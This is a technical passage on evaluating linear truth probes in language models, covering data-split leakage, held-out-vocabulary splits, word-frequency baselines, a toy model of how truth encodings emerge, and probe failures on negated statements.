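Splitting by row usually makes a test too easy, but with one-word pairs it can make the test too hard, for a probe as well as for a text classifier. Write the vectors of a pair as $s+d$ for the true statement and $s-d$ for the false one, where $s$ is their average and $d$ is half their difference. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives them the scores

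$$w^{\top}s+w^{\top}d \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^{\top}s-w^{\top}d.$$

If both statements are in the training data, $w^{\top}s$ moves both scores in the same direction and cannot separate them, so the probe has to use $d$. If only the true statement is in the training data, the probe can also fit its label by making $w^{\top}s$ large. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are training statements, it can do this for nearly every subject at once. The matching false statement in the test data then also gets a high score, and the probe wrongly outputs "true" unless $w^{\top}d$ is large enough to compensate.

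In the extreme case, the probe uses only $s$. If a fraction $t$ of the statements is used for training, about the same fraction of the test statements have their twin in the training data, and the probe gets all of these wrong. It gets half of the rest right by chance, so its accuracy is $(1-t)/2$, or 10% for an 80/20 split.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with passages, in which one version of each example replaces the correct answer in the passage with another name or value of the same type. The probe had to identify, from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether the passage conflicted with the answer the model would give from memory. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a row-level split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. There were only 852 training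 activations, each a vector of 3,584 numbers, so the probe could easily memorise examples.

At the best layer, the probe reached about 0.88 with the corrected split. Leakage distorts the results most at layers where the signal of interest is weak compared with the differences between subjects. It can therefore lead to the wrong choice of layer, and Yen concludes that layers should not be chosen by their accuracy under a leaky split.

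An accuracy well below chance can also mean that the classes are separable but the probe has the sign reversed. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found this after training models to suppress memorised text. They therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction raises even an uninformative score above 0.5, so they compare the result with results for shuffled labels. The same correction would turn the 0.244 from Yen's leaky split into 0.756, making an artefact of the split look like a fairly strong signal. Researchers have to rule out leaked pairs before they interpret a reversed score.

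Memorised combinations of words can have the same effect. Garg trained boosted trees on the words of *cities* and tested them on *neg_cities*, where the same combinations have the opposite labels. The trees scored 0.35, while a linear classifier, which cannot store combinations, scored 0.47.

Leakage raises accuracy when near-copies in the training and test sets have the same label. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment that should have given an AUROC near chance but gave one close to 1.0. The split had put some copies of identical or nearly identical vectors in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping all copies on the same side of the split removed the problem. Rewordings of the same statement could have this effect in datasets of one-word pairs.

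Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained error-detecting probes on multiple variants of the same base problems. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. The probes were nearly perfect with or without grouping, which fits the explanation above, since a probe gains little from memorising when the signal is strong.

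Leaked pairs with opposite labels can only have made it harder for truth probes trained on *cities* to reach their high published accuracies. But accuracy rises if a slot word appears more often in true statements than in false ones in both the training and test sets, and grouping the pairs does not prevent this.

### Building a held-out-vocabulary split

A split by slot word works best if the researcher makes it before choosing any false values:

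1. List the slot words and divide them at random into training, validation and test words.
2. Put each subject in the part that contains its true value. If "France" and "Peru" are training words, then Paris, Lyon, Lima and Cusco are training subjects.
3. Draw each subject's false value from the other slot words in the same part, balancing each word's true and false uses where possible.
4. Keep all statements about a subject together, including both members of each pair and any rewordings or negations.
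5. Split the slot words into tokens with the model's own software and look for pieces that occur in more than one part. "South Korea" and "South Africa" share "South", for example. Move such words into the same part and repeat from step 2.
6. Repeat the procedure with several random divisions, because one result may depend on which words happened to be in the test.

The validation words need to be separate too. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that when the validation set shares words with the training set, tuning favours settings that help the model memorise. For a truth probe, this could mean choosing a layer where slot words are easy to read.

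Balancing can be harder in a small subset of the data. Suppose the test words cover 20% of the cities in the dataset, and one of those words names a country with 11%. That country then has 55% of the test cities, so its name alone gives at least 55% accuracy on the test subset, however the researcher chooses the false values. A probe that has never seen the word cannot learn this imbalance from the labels, but the imbalance could still raise or lower its accuracy by chance.

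A held-out number word can share its parts with words in the training set. If a researcher holds out 9 of the 45 number words in *larger_than* and trains on the other 36, both "sixty" and "one" will almost certainly occur in training numbers even if "sixty-one" does not. A text classifier that has learned a weight for each tens word and each units word could then compare numbers that were not in its training data. To prevent this, the researcher would have to hold out whole tens, such as all the sixties and all the eighties. Even then, the classifier could use the units to compare sixty-one with sixty-four.

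Garg found a similar effect in a dataset of New York City locations, where the task is to predict a place's coordinates. The published split keeps locations in the same complex together, but a classifier given only the spelling of the names still explains 33% of the variance in the test data. Garg thinks this is probably because names from different complexes share borough names and numbers.

### Why splitting afterwards discards data

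If the dataset already exists, its false values come from the whole vocabulary. A pair such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in India" is then unusable whenever "France" is a training word and "India" is a test word. Suppose the training words account for a share $a$ of both true and false values, and that the two values in a pair are independent. The shares of pairs left for training and test are

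$$a^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-a)^2,$$

and the remaining $2a(1-a)$ are lost. With $a=0.8$, 64% of the pairs remain for training and only 4% for testing. In *cities*, with its 748 pairs, that would be about 479 training pairs and 30 test pairs, with 239 discarded.

This simple model fits the word-relation studies fairly well. For two equal halves, it predicts that 50% of the pairs are lost, and Levy and co-authors discarded about that share. For the three parts that Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan used, it predicts that 42% of the pairs survive, and 40% did.

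Discarding only the unusable false statement and keeping its true twin would save some data but create a new imbalance. With $a=0.8$, the test set would keep all the true statements about test countries but only a fifth of the false statements about the same cities, so it would be about five-sixths true. The training set would keep all its true statements but only 80% of the false ones, so the typical slot word would occur more often in true statements than in false ones.

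### Leaving out a whole topic

Azaria and Mitchell's test on a left-out topic is close to a vocabulary holdout, because most slot words in that topic are new to the probe. Servedio and colleagues reproduced the experiment in 2025 with 20 probes for each of five layers. They also repeated a comparison that uses the same kind of classifier on activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

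| Test topic | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Scientific facts | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

These are the reproduced accuracies at the best layer of each of the two larger models. The averages are within half a percentage point of the original results.

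The BERT result is a useful baseline because BERT's vectors, unlike word counts, reflect similarity between words. If the probe for Llama 2 succeeded only because the true statements in every topic contain similar kinds of words, a classifier on BERT's activations should have been able to use some of the same cues, but the BERT classifier scored only four points above chance. The comparison is not exact because the two models represent words differently, so a cue that is easy to read from Llama 2's vectors may be harder to read from BERT's.

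The topics share some vocabulary, since statements about cities name countries and statements about companies name the country of their headquarters. This overlap probably contributes little to the scores, because BERT's two lowest are on these two topics.

The probe for Llama 2 did worst on chemical elements. This may be because it lost the "solid" shortcut, but facts about elements may also be harder for the model. Leaving out a topic changes the subjects, the wording and the relation as well as the slot words, so the test cannot show which change lowered the score.

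### How recent truth-probe studies split their data

Very few truth-probe studies appear to hold out slot words entirely. Poulis and colleagues use 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, and *How Context Shapes Truth* uses an 80/20 split. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains its neural-network probe with six-fold cross-validation, keeping true and false statements balanced in every fold. None of these descriptions mentions separating the slot words.

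Some studies go further by separating facts or subject-object pairs between training and test data, but they don't hold out individual words. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains a probe on 2,000 questions from four relations, filtered so that no facts overlap with the test set, but different facts can have the same answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put each subject-object pair in only one part of the data, so "Riga" with "Latvia" cannot occur in both training and test, but "Latvia" can occur in both with different cities.

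Testing probes on unseen words is practical. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this with probes that predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. No word or token from the training data appears in the validation or test data, so memorising counts for particular words does not help. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of how much accuracy falls for truth probes on one-word pairs when every slot word is new. The best available evidence is indirect. Truth probes still reach good accuracy when whole topics are left out of training, and text-only baselines are close to chance on *cities*.

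### When new words resemble old ones

Good accuracy on unseen slot words does not rule out a shortcut based on their similarity to the training words. Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), in *Relational Word Embeddings*, cite an experiment in which a method predicted that Moscow, as well as Berlin, is the capital of Germany, because the two cities have similar vectors. Similarly, a truth probe that had learned to separate European from African countries would apply that rule to new countries.

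If a model's vectors for number words vary steadily with size, a probe trained on *larger_than* could compare numbers it has never seen without using any general signal for truth.

Holding out groups of similar words makes the test stricter. For example, a researcher could train a probe on countries in some continents and test it on countries in others. Garg mentions a precedent from research on whether language models represent geography, where probes did only slightly better than chance on New York boroughs absent from their training data.

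A control can measure how much similarity remains after the split. Rupa and Andy wanted to detect whether a model had memorised a passage. A probe could perfectly separate one memorised passage from a paraphrase from the tokens alone, so they trained on several passages and tested on another. They then repeated this with two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy on held-out passages still reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. Testing on new text had removed only part of the unwanted signal, so Rupa and Andy subtracted the control accuracy from the main result.

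For one-word pairs, a researcher could build a similar control by exchanging the subjects so that every slot word gets a new subject that makes its statement false. The statements would still be grouped by whether their slot words originally came from a true or a false statement. If a probe could still separate the groups on held-out words, it would have to be using a property of the slot words or an accidental difference between the new combinations.

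### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A probe may score lower on new slot words even if the original probe didn't rely on memorised words, because the new split may leave less training data or lead the probe to learn something different. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute the drop in their pattern-based network's score to a change in what it learned. With a random split, the network learned specific patterns, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but with separate vocabularies it learned only "X is Y" for the same relations. This general pattern also matches phrases like "chocolate is a big problem".

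A fairer comparison would train two probes on equally large sets and test them on the same statements. One training set would exclude the test's slot words, and the other would include them with different subjects. If the second probe did better, the cause would be its exposure to those words rather than the amount of data. Some of the benefit might still not come from the shortcut, since training on statements containing "France" could also help a probe recognise how the model represents correct statements about France. Using each word equally often in true and false training statements would help to separate these explanations.

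Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan also question whether testing only on unseen words is realistic. In most applications, a classifier has already seen at least one of the two words in a pair, and knowing that "animal" is often a category is useful. This objection applies less to truth probes, because the share of true statements among those containing "France" depends on how the researcher chose the false countries. Learning that share does not help a probe outside the dataset.

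A probe trained on part of the vocabulary has different weights from one trained on all of it, so testing an existing probe requires new statements whose slot words were absent from its training data. The *cities* dataset leaves few unused countries because it covers cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants around the world. The remaining countries are mostly small ones such as Iceland and Bhutan, so a low score on them could also mean that the model learned little about their cities.

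## Controlled tasks in which no single word predicts truth

Natural facts have uneven word frequencies, but an artificial task can make every word equally common in true and false statements. If a linear probe can still separate true from false statements in a language model trained on that task, the signal does not come from word frequencies. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues designed such a task and trained small models on it from scratch in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025).

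### The toy world

Each training example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'y'$: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "Paris France Rome Italy". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, the generator gives both subjects their correct attributes. Otherwise it draws both attributes uniformly at random from the full list. The two statements are therefore both true or both false, except when a random draw happens to pick the correct attribute.

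This correlation gives the model a reason to track truth. If the first statement is false, the second attribute is unpredictable, and the model does better to spread its probability over many attributes. When there are many attributes, knowing whether the example is true reduces the average loss on $y'$ by about

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$, the value in the main experiments. Real text has some of the same correlation. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as they would be by chance.

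The main experiments use 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with each attribute correct for one subject. Each attribute makes up 1/512 of the true statements, because all subjects are equally likely, and 1/512 of the false ones, because the random draw favours none. The frequency formula therefore gives an accuracy of exactly 50% for the attribute word alone, and the subject word is just as uninformative. Uniform random replacement would not keep the accuracy at 50% if some attributes were correct for more subjects than others. With the shares of the four-country example (50%, 30%, 10% and 10%), each country would make up 25% of the false statements, and the country alone would give 65%.

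In the toy world, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. Errors are random, so no false attribute rivals it in frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct completion 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that reproducing the training frequencies would give. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of all sizes showed no preference for the correct answer. The toy world is therefore a favourable case, and the same mechanism could pick out a widespread misconception as the correct attribute.

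### How one layer separates matches from mismatches

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a single attention layer that averages over all the tokens so far. Each word has an input coordinate, which records that the word is present, and an output coordinate, which raises the word's probability as the next token. Write $e$ for input coordinates and $u$ for output coordinates. Before averaging, the model multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix $W$, which after training has approximately this effect:

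$$We_x=-\alpha\,e_x+\beta\,u_{g(x)},\qquad We_y=\alpha\,e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta\,u_y.$$

A subject thus contributes the attribute the model expects and subtracts itself. An attribute contributes the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself from the expected outputs. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$ and suppose that the matrix's effects on the position coordinates cancel. The state at the first attribute is then

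$$v=e_y+p_2+\tfrac12\big(-e_x+e_{g^{-1}(y)}+u_{g(x)}-u_y\big),$$

where $p_2$ marks the second position. If the stated attribute matches the expected one, everything in the brackets cancels. If not, four terms remain.

| Statement | Paris (input) | Lima (input) | France (output) | Peru (output) | Stated word | Position | Length of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |
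| Lima Peru | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |
| Paris Peru | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ |
| Lima France | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ |

A linear probe cannot use this pattern yet, for the same reason it cannot use separate scores for the city and the country. The leftover terms of the two false statements have opposite signs, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false vectors.

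The states do differ in length, and layer normalisation turns this into a linear difference. In the simplified model, it divides each vector by its length. The position coordinate was 1 in every state, but it becomes $1/1.41=0.71$ for true statements and $1/1.73=0.58$ for false ones. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies all four statements correctly. (The published proof drops the factor of ½ when it computes the lengths, which exaggerates the gap but does not affect the argument.)

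Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the same trick in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* to separate the points (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0), a standard problem that no linear classifier can solve. They rotate the points by 45 degrees and set one of each point's coordinates to 0.5. This puts the first two points at (0, 0.5) and the others at (±0.71, 0.5). Scaling every point to length 1 changes the shared coordinate to 1 for the first two and 0.58 for the others.

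The toy model also uses the difference when it predicts the second attribute. After "Paris France Rome", the contributions of the first statement cancel and Italy has the highest score. After "Paris Peru Rome", France and Italy tie, so the model is less confident. Normalisation increases this difference in confidence, because true examples have shorter vectors and therefore larger scores after division.

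### When the signal appears in training

In the simplified model, the part of $W$ that maps subjects to their attributes forms first, and the part that maps attributes back to subjects forms last. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a version of the model without position coordinates, three large gradient steps can produce the whole structure.

They then trained models in which the word vectors and attention could also change, and fitted logistic regressions to the activations on balanced sets of true and false examples. With 256-dimensional vectors and $\rho=0.99$, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first statement was false. The activations on true and false examples abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around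 the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false examples.

The regressions were at chance at the embedding layer, as expected from the word counts. They were still at chance after attention and succeeded only after normalisation, which agrees with the simplified analysis.

A higher share of true examples delayed the truth signal, but it still emerged at $\rho=0.999$. It did not emerge at $\rho=1$, although the simplified analysis predicts that it should. This is probably because a model with trainable attention learns to attend only to the current subject when the first statement is never false. The best readout position also varied. In one-layer models, truth was much easier to read at the second subject than at the first attribute. In four of five runs with three layers, the signal formed at the first attribute and attention then copied it to the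 second subject. A token after a statement can therefore receive a truth signal already computed at an earlier token, as well as copies of the words.

### From the toy world to pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on CounterFact, one relation at a time. They again paired each statement with another of the same truth value. The models memorised the facts first, and by the end of training their last layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. In the pretrained model Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier reached over 95% accuracy at all middle and late layers on statements about the languages people speak.

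These results are weaker evidence because the statements are again natural facts, so their word frequencies may be uneven, and Ravfogel and colleagues report no text-only baseline. Garg's floor of 0.53 for CounterFact cannot replace that baseline, because it covers a mixture of relations, and a single relation can be far less balanced than the mixture.

Llama-3-8B also reacted to false context as the toy world predicts. It gave the correct language about 4.6 times less probability after two false statements than after two true ones. This comparison does not use a probe, so a shortcut in a probe cannot explain the difference.

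Ravfogel and colleagues could follow the signal over the course of training in Pythia-6.9B because its developers released copies of the model from many stages. Each prompt contained four statements, the first three of which were either all true or all false. The probe predicted whether those three were true, not whether the fourth was.

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the context probe |
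|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation and separability rose together, without the long delay seen in the toy models. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced the separability in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal grew gradually over many layers. Pythia also has nonlinear feed-forward steps, which could compare the expected and stated attributes in other ways. The toy mechanism is therefore one possible way to produce a linear truth signal, but probably not the main one in this model.

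Wu and Wei's dataset offers a different kind of evidence from natural facts, because they compared probes across model sizes. Probes that read every layer and token reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.94 on the 72-billion-parameter version. Both models were tested on the same true and false statements, so the best possible rule based on slot-word frequencies was also the same. The improvement therefore probably reflects what the larger model adds, which could include better estimates of association or probability as well as truth.

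The small number of labels needed also suggests that the probe was not just learning word frequencies. On the largest model, it got halfway from chance to its best performance with only about 240 labelled statements. Those statements can teach a probe the frequencies of at most about 240 slot words, and the dataset covers 37 relations.

### Balancing the words of the answer

The toy world balances the words a model reads, but a probe at the end of a prompt can also pick up the word the model is about to output. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, controlled for this with a game whose prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. It answers with a letter, following a code in the prompt such as L for 0 and K for 1. Each trial uses a new pair of letters and a new assignment.

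Jayabahu measured the correlation between the prescribed answer and whether its letter came first or second alphabetically. It was between −0.048 and −0.012 in every configuration of the main comparison, so the letter's place in the pair is almost no help in predicting which value the model should report. Like a word count, the correlation depends on the sampled trials and not on the model. However, the code balances only the symbols, so a model that always answered "1" to rivals would still use both letters about equally often.

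Jayabahu ran a second control on a version of the game without a code, where the answer is the digit itself and the symbol always coincides with the prescribed answer. Here balancing is impossible, so the control removes a direction from the activations. Let $d=u_1-u_0$ be the difference between the output vectors of the two digits. Each activation vector $x$ becomes

$$\tilde x=x-\frac{d^{\top}x}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d,$$

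which has no component along $d$. After refitting, the probe's AUROC was 0.000, as before, for a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards to play the game, and went from 0.998 to 0.997 for a Llama-3.1-8B model that followed instructions. An AUROC of 0.000 is a perfectly reversed ranking, so both probes had a strong signal that did not depend on this direction. Jayabahu calls the control limited, because the activations may encode the answer along other directions that the refitted probe can use. For one-word pairs about countries, removing even the differences between the slot words' own vectors would take up to about 200 directions.

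### A truth signal among unevenly used words

The toy world shows that a linear truth signal can exist without any word-frequency cue. The simplified model can show why a probe trained on ordinary one-word pairs might still not find that signal.

Suppose the model has learned one city for each of four countries, and its normalised states are those derived above. A researcher now builds a probing dataset with the uneven frequencies of the first four-country example. "China" makes up 50% of the true statements and 16.7% of the false ones, while "Peru" makes up 10% and 30%. The mass-mean probe's weight on the position coordinate, which separates true from false perfectly, is $0.71-0.58=0.13$. Its weight on the input coordinate for "China" is

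$$0.5\times0.71-0.167\times0.58\approx0.26,$$

twice as large. Adding up all the coordinates, the false statement "Lima China" gets a score of 0.31 and the true statement "Lima Peru" only 0.02. The probe ranks them the wrong way round, although the vectors contain a perfect linear truth signal.

Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would classify every statement in this dataset correctly, because it can put as much weight as it needs on the position coordinate. As the penalty grows, the regression's direction approaches that of the mass-mean probe, and the word frequencies matter more.

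## Transfer to other wordings and interventions on the model

A mass-mean probe can miss a truth signal in the activations if its training data uses some words unevenly across true and false statements. Transfer tests can reveal this problem in an already trained probe. The researcher applies the probe unchanged to a second dataset, where the word cues from the first no longer predict whether a statement is true.

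### What a word cue predicts on new data

In the four-country example, the rule that outputs "true" for China and India and "false" for Peru and Chad is right 70% of the time. None of these countries occurs in the Spanish translations, so the rule's accuracy there is 50%. On negated copies such as "The city of Lima is not in China", the countries stay the same but every label reverses, so accuracy falls to 30%. In general, a word rule with accuracy $A$ on the original statements has accuracy $1-A$ on their negations. A weak cue can therefore cause only a weak reversal. For example, a rule that is right 52% of the time on the original statements is still right 48% of the time on the negated ones.

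Some transfer tests cannot detect the shortcut. "Paris is located in France" has the same slot word and the same label as "The city of Paris is in France", so a word cue works equally well on both. Bao and colleagues found that four kinds of probe trained on single statements all transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions, but these combined statements reused the facts from the training data. A country that occurs more often in true single statements also tends to occur more often in true conjunctions, so a probe that relies on the shortcut could also transfer.

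### Four published transfers

Garg trained text classifiers on the same source datasets as Marks and Tegmark and tested them on the same target datasets. The table compares the accuracies of these text-only baselines with the published accuracies of the mass-mean probes on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Training data → test data | Floor (95% interval) | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
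|---|---|---|---|
| *larger_than* + *smaller_than* → *sp_en_trans* | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| *cities* + *neg_cities* → *neg_sp_en_trans* | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| *larger_than* → *smaller_than* | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| *cities* → *neg_cities* | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |

**From numbers to translations.** A probe can't learn from number comparisons which English words are correct translations, and the floor is at chance. Both probes reach 0.97, which is 94% of the headroom. Association is also unlikely to explain this result, because every pair of numbers occurs in both orders with opposite labels, so the two words are equally strongly associated in true and false statements. The probes could still be tracking probability, because true translations are nearly always more probable than false ones.

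**From cities to negated translations.** The correlation between truth and log probability on *neg_sp_en_trans* is −0.89, so a probe that tracked probability would score far below chance, as would one that tracked association. Accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 are strong evidence against both explanations. However, a probe could still score well by using a signal for whether the Spanish and English words match, reversed whenever the sentence contains "not". For statements this simple, such a signal is hard to tell apart from truth.

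The text classifier trained on *larger_than* gets every statement in *smaller_than* wrong, because the number cues it learned all reverse. The 13B probe is wrong 93% of the time, as expected if it relies on word cues. But the model may also represent which of the two numbers is greater, and a probe that reads this would make the same errors. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements in the two datasets separate along opposite directions in the 13B model and along a common direction in the 70B model.

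The 70B probe nevertheless scores only 0.55. Its direction may combine a truth component with a size-order component. Both components raise the scores of true statements in *larger_than*, but they oppose each other in *smaller_than*, where accuracy would be near chance if the two are about equally strong.

**From cities to negated cities.** The floor of 0.35 comes from memorised combinations of city and country, not from single words. A slot-word cue that is right about 52% of the time could lower the 70B probe's accuracy only to 0.48, but the probe scores 0.37. Most of the reversal must therefore come from something else, such as association, probability or memorised combinations. The 13B probe scores 0.75, so the larger model does worse here, though this may depend on the layer as well as the size. In the 13B model, the true and false statements in *cities* and *neg_cities* separate in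 opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

### Why negated copies remove the cue

Adding *neg_cities* to the training data balances the slot words exactly. Suppose a country $w$ appears in a share $p(w)$ of the true statements in *cities* and $q(w)$ of the false ones. Negation swaps these shares, so in the combined data $w$ appears in a share $\tfrac12(p(w)+q(w))$ of the statements under each label. The slot word alone then predicts the label with 50% accuracy, however unbalanced the original set was. The cities and the word "not" are balanced as well. Since no single word correlates with the label, the best logistic regression on the words has zero weights.

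A rule that adds up hand-set word weights can still do better than chance. One such rule gives "Paris", "France" and "not" one point each, gives every other word zero, and outputs "true" when the total is two or more.

| Statement | Points | Rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2 | true | true |
| Paris is in Peru | 1 | false | false |
| Lima is in France | 1 | false | false |
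| Lima is in Peru | 0 | false | **true** |
| Paris is not in France | 3 | true | **false** |
| Paris is not in Peru | 2 | true | true |
| Lima is not in France | 2 | true | true |
| Lima is not in Peru | 1 | false | false |

The rule classifies six of the eight statements correctly (75%). Logistic regression does not find it because log loss depends on how far each score is from the threshold as well as on which side it falls. With a threshold of 1.5, the six correctly classified statements are each on the right side by 0.5 and the two errors are each on the wrong side by 1.5, so the distances cancel exactly. The average log loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always predicts a probability of one half, and rescaling the weights cannot bring it below 0.69.

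No additive rule can exceed 75% on the combined data. The rule must give the true country a higher weight than the false one to classify both affirmative statements about a city correctly, but must give the false country the higher weight to classify both negated statements correctly. It can therefore get at most three of the four statements about each city right. A probe that used only copied word identities would have the same limit, and would usually score near 50% after ordinary fitting.

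For the mass-mean probe, the combined direction is the average of the separate ones:

$$\theta_{\text{both}}=\tfrac12\big(\theta_{\text{cities}}+\theta_{\text{neg}}\big).$$

Marks and Tegmark expected this mixture to help because any feature that relates to truth in opposite ways in the two datasets cancels out. Average accuracy on the other datasets did rise, mostly because results on *neg_sp_en_trans* improved. Adding *smaller_than* to *larger_than* also helped, although neither resembles the other test sets.

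The cancellation is less certain for activations than for word counts, because it requires "France" to contribute the same vector to the readout position with and without "not". If the model processes the country name differently in negated sentences, some of the word cue can remain.

### Failures on negated statements

Before Marks and Tegmark's study, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural networks on activations from three late layers of LLaMA-30B and kept the best of ten for each layer and test set. Probes trained on the other topics classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, but their accuracy was only 37% to 41% on negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 72% to 77% on statements about companies and 43% to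 56% on their negations.

Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last word instead of the full stop, so the probes had direct access to the slot word's own vector. Even so, memorised words poorly explain the result on the scientific facts. The probes had not trained on that topic, so a useless cue should have left them at 50% accuracy, but they scored 37%. To fall that far below chance, a probe needs a feature that works across topics and reverses under negation.

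Levinstein and Herrmann then added to the training data all the affirmative statements on the tested topic and 550 negated statements about the other topic. Accuracy rose to only 53–60% on negated facts and 57–63% on negated companies. They concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth. However, negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a feature that reverses under negation still fitted nearly all of it. Marks and Tegmark used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and their probes transferred well. They also used linear probes, other models and earlier layers, so the balance may not be the only reason for the better transfer.

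Vicidomini found an even sharper reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using activations at the full stop. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such reversals with two directions. They approximate the activation vector of a statement on topic $i$ as

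$$a=\mu_i+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average vector, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so in affirmative sentences and points the other way in negated ones.

A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G+t_P$, up to scale. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

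$$(t_G+t_P)^{\top}(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe therefore reverses when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. In Vicidomini's data, the truth directions fitted separately to affirmative and negated statements have a cosine similarity of −0.415. If the two directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$, which is consistent with the reversal.

The lengths change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on *cities* in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On *neg_cities*, the probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more. The formula predicts this pattern.

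These results may also help explain why some models appear to pass the negation test and others fail. Bao and colleagues tested each model at one layer and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negations of all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' capability. But they tested the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, and a later layer might have given a better result.

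### Word identity, association or polarity

The name "polarity-sensitive" describes only how $t_P$ behaves, not what the model encodes along it. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both versions with "Peru". So $t_P$ separates statements by whether the city and country match, regardless of "not". A direction that encodes association would do the same, and Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an explanation for the opposite directions in early layers.

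Early-layer probes must be detecting something closer to a match between subject and slot word than to sentence polarity. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as mainly capturing polarity, but a feature that recorded only whether a sentence contains "not" would have the same value in every affirmative training statement. It could not separate the true ones from the false ones, so it could not cause the reversal.

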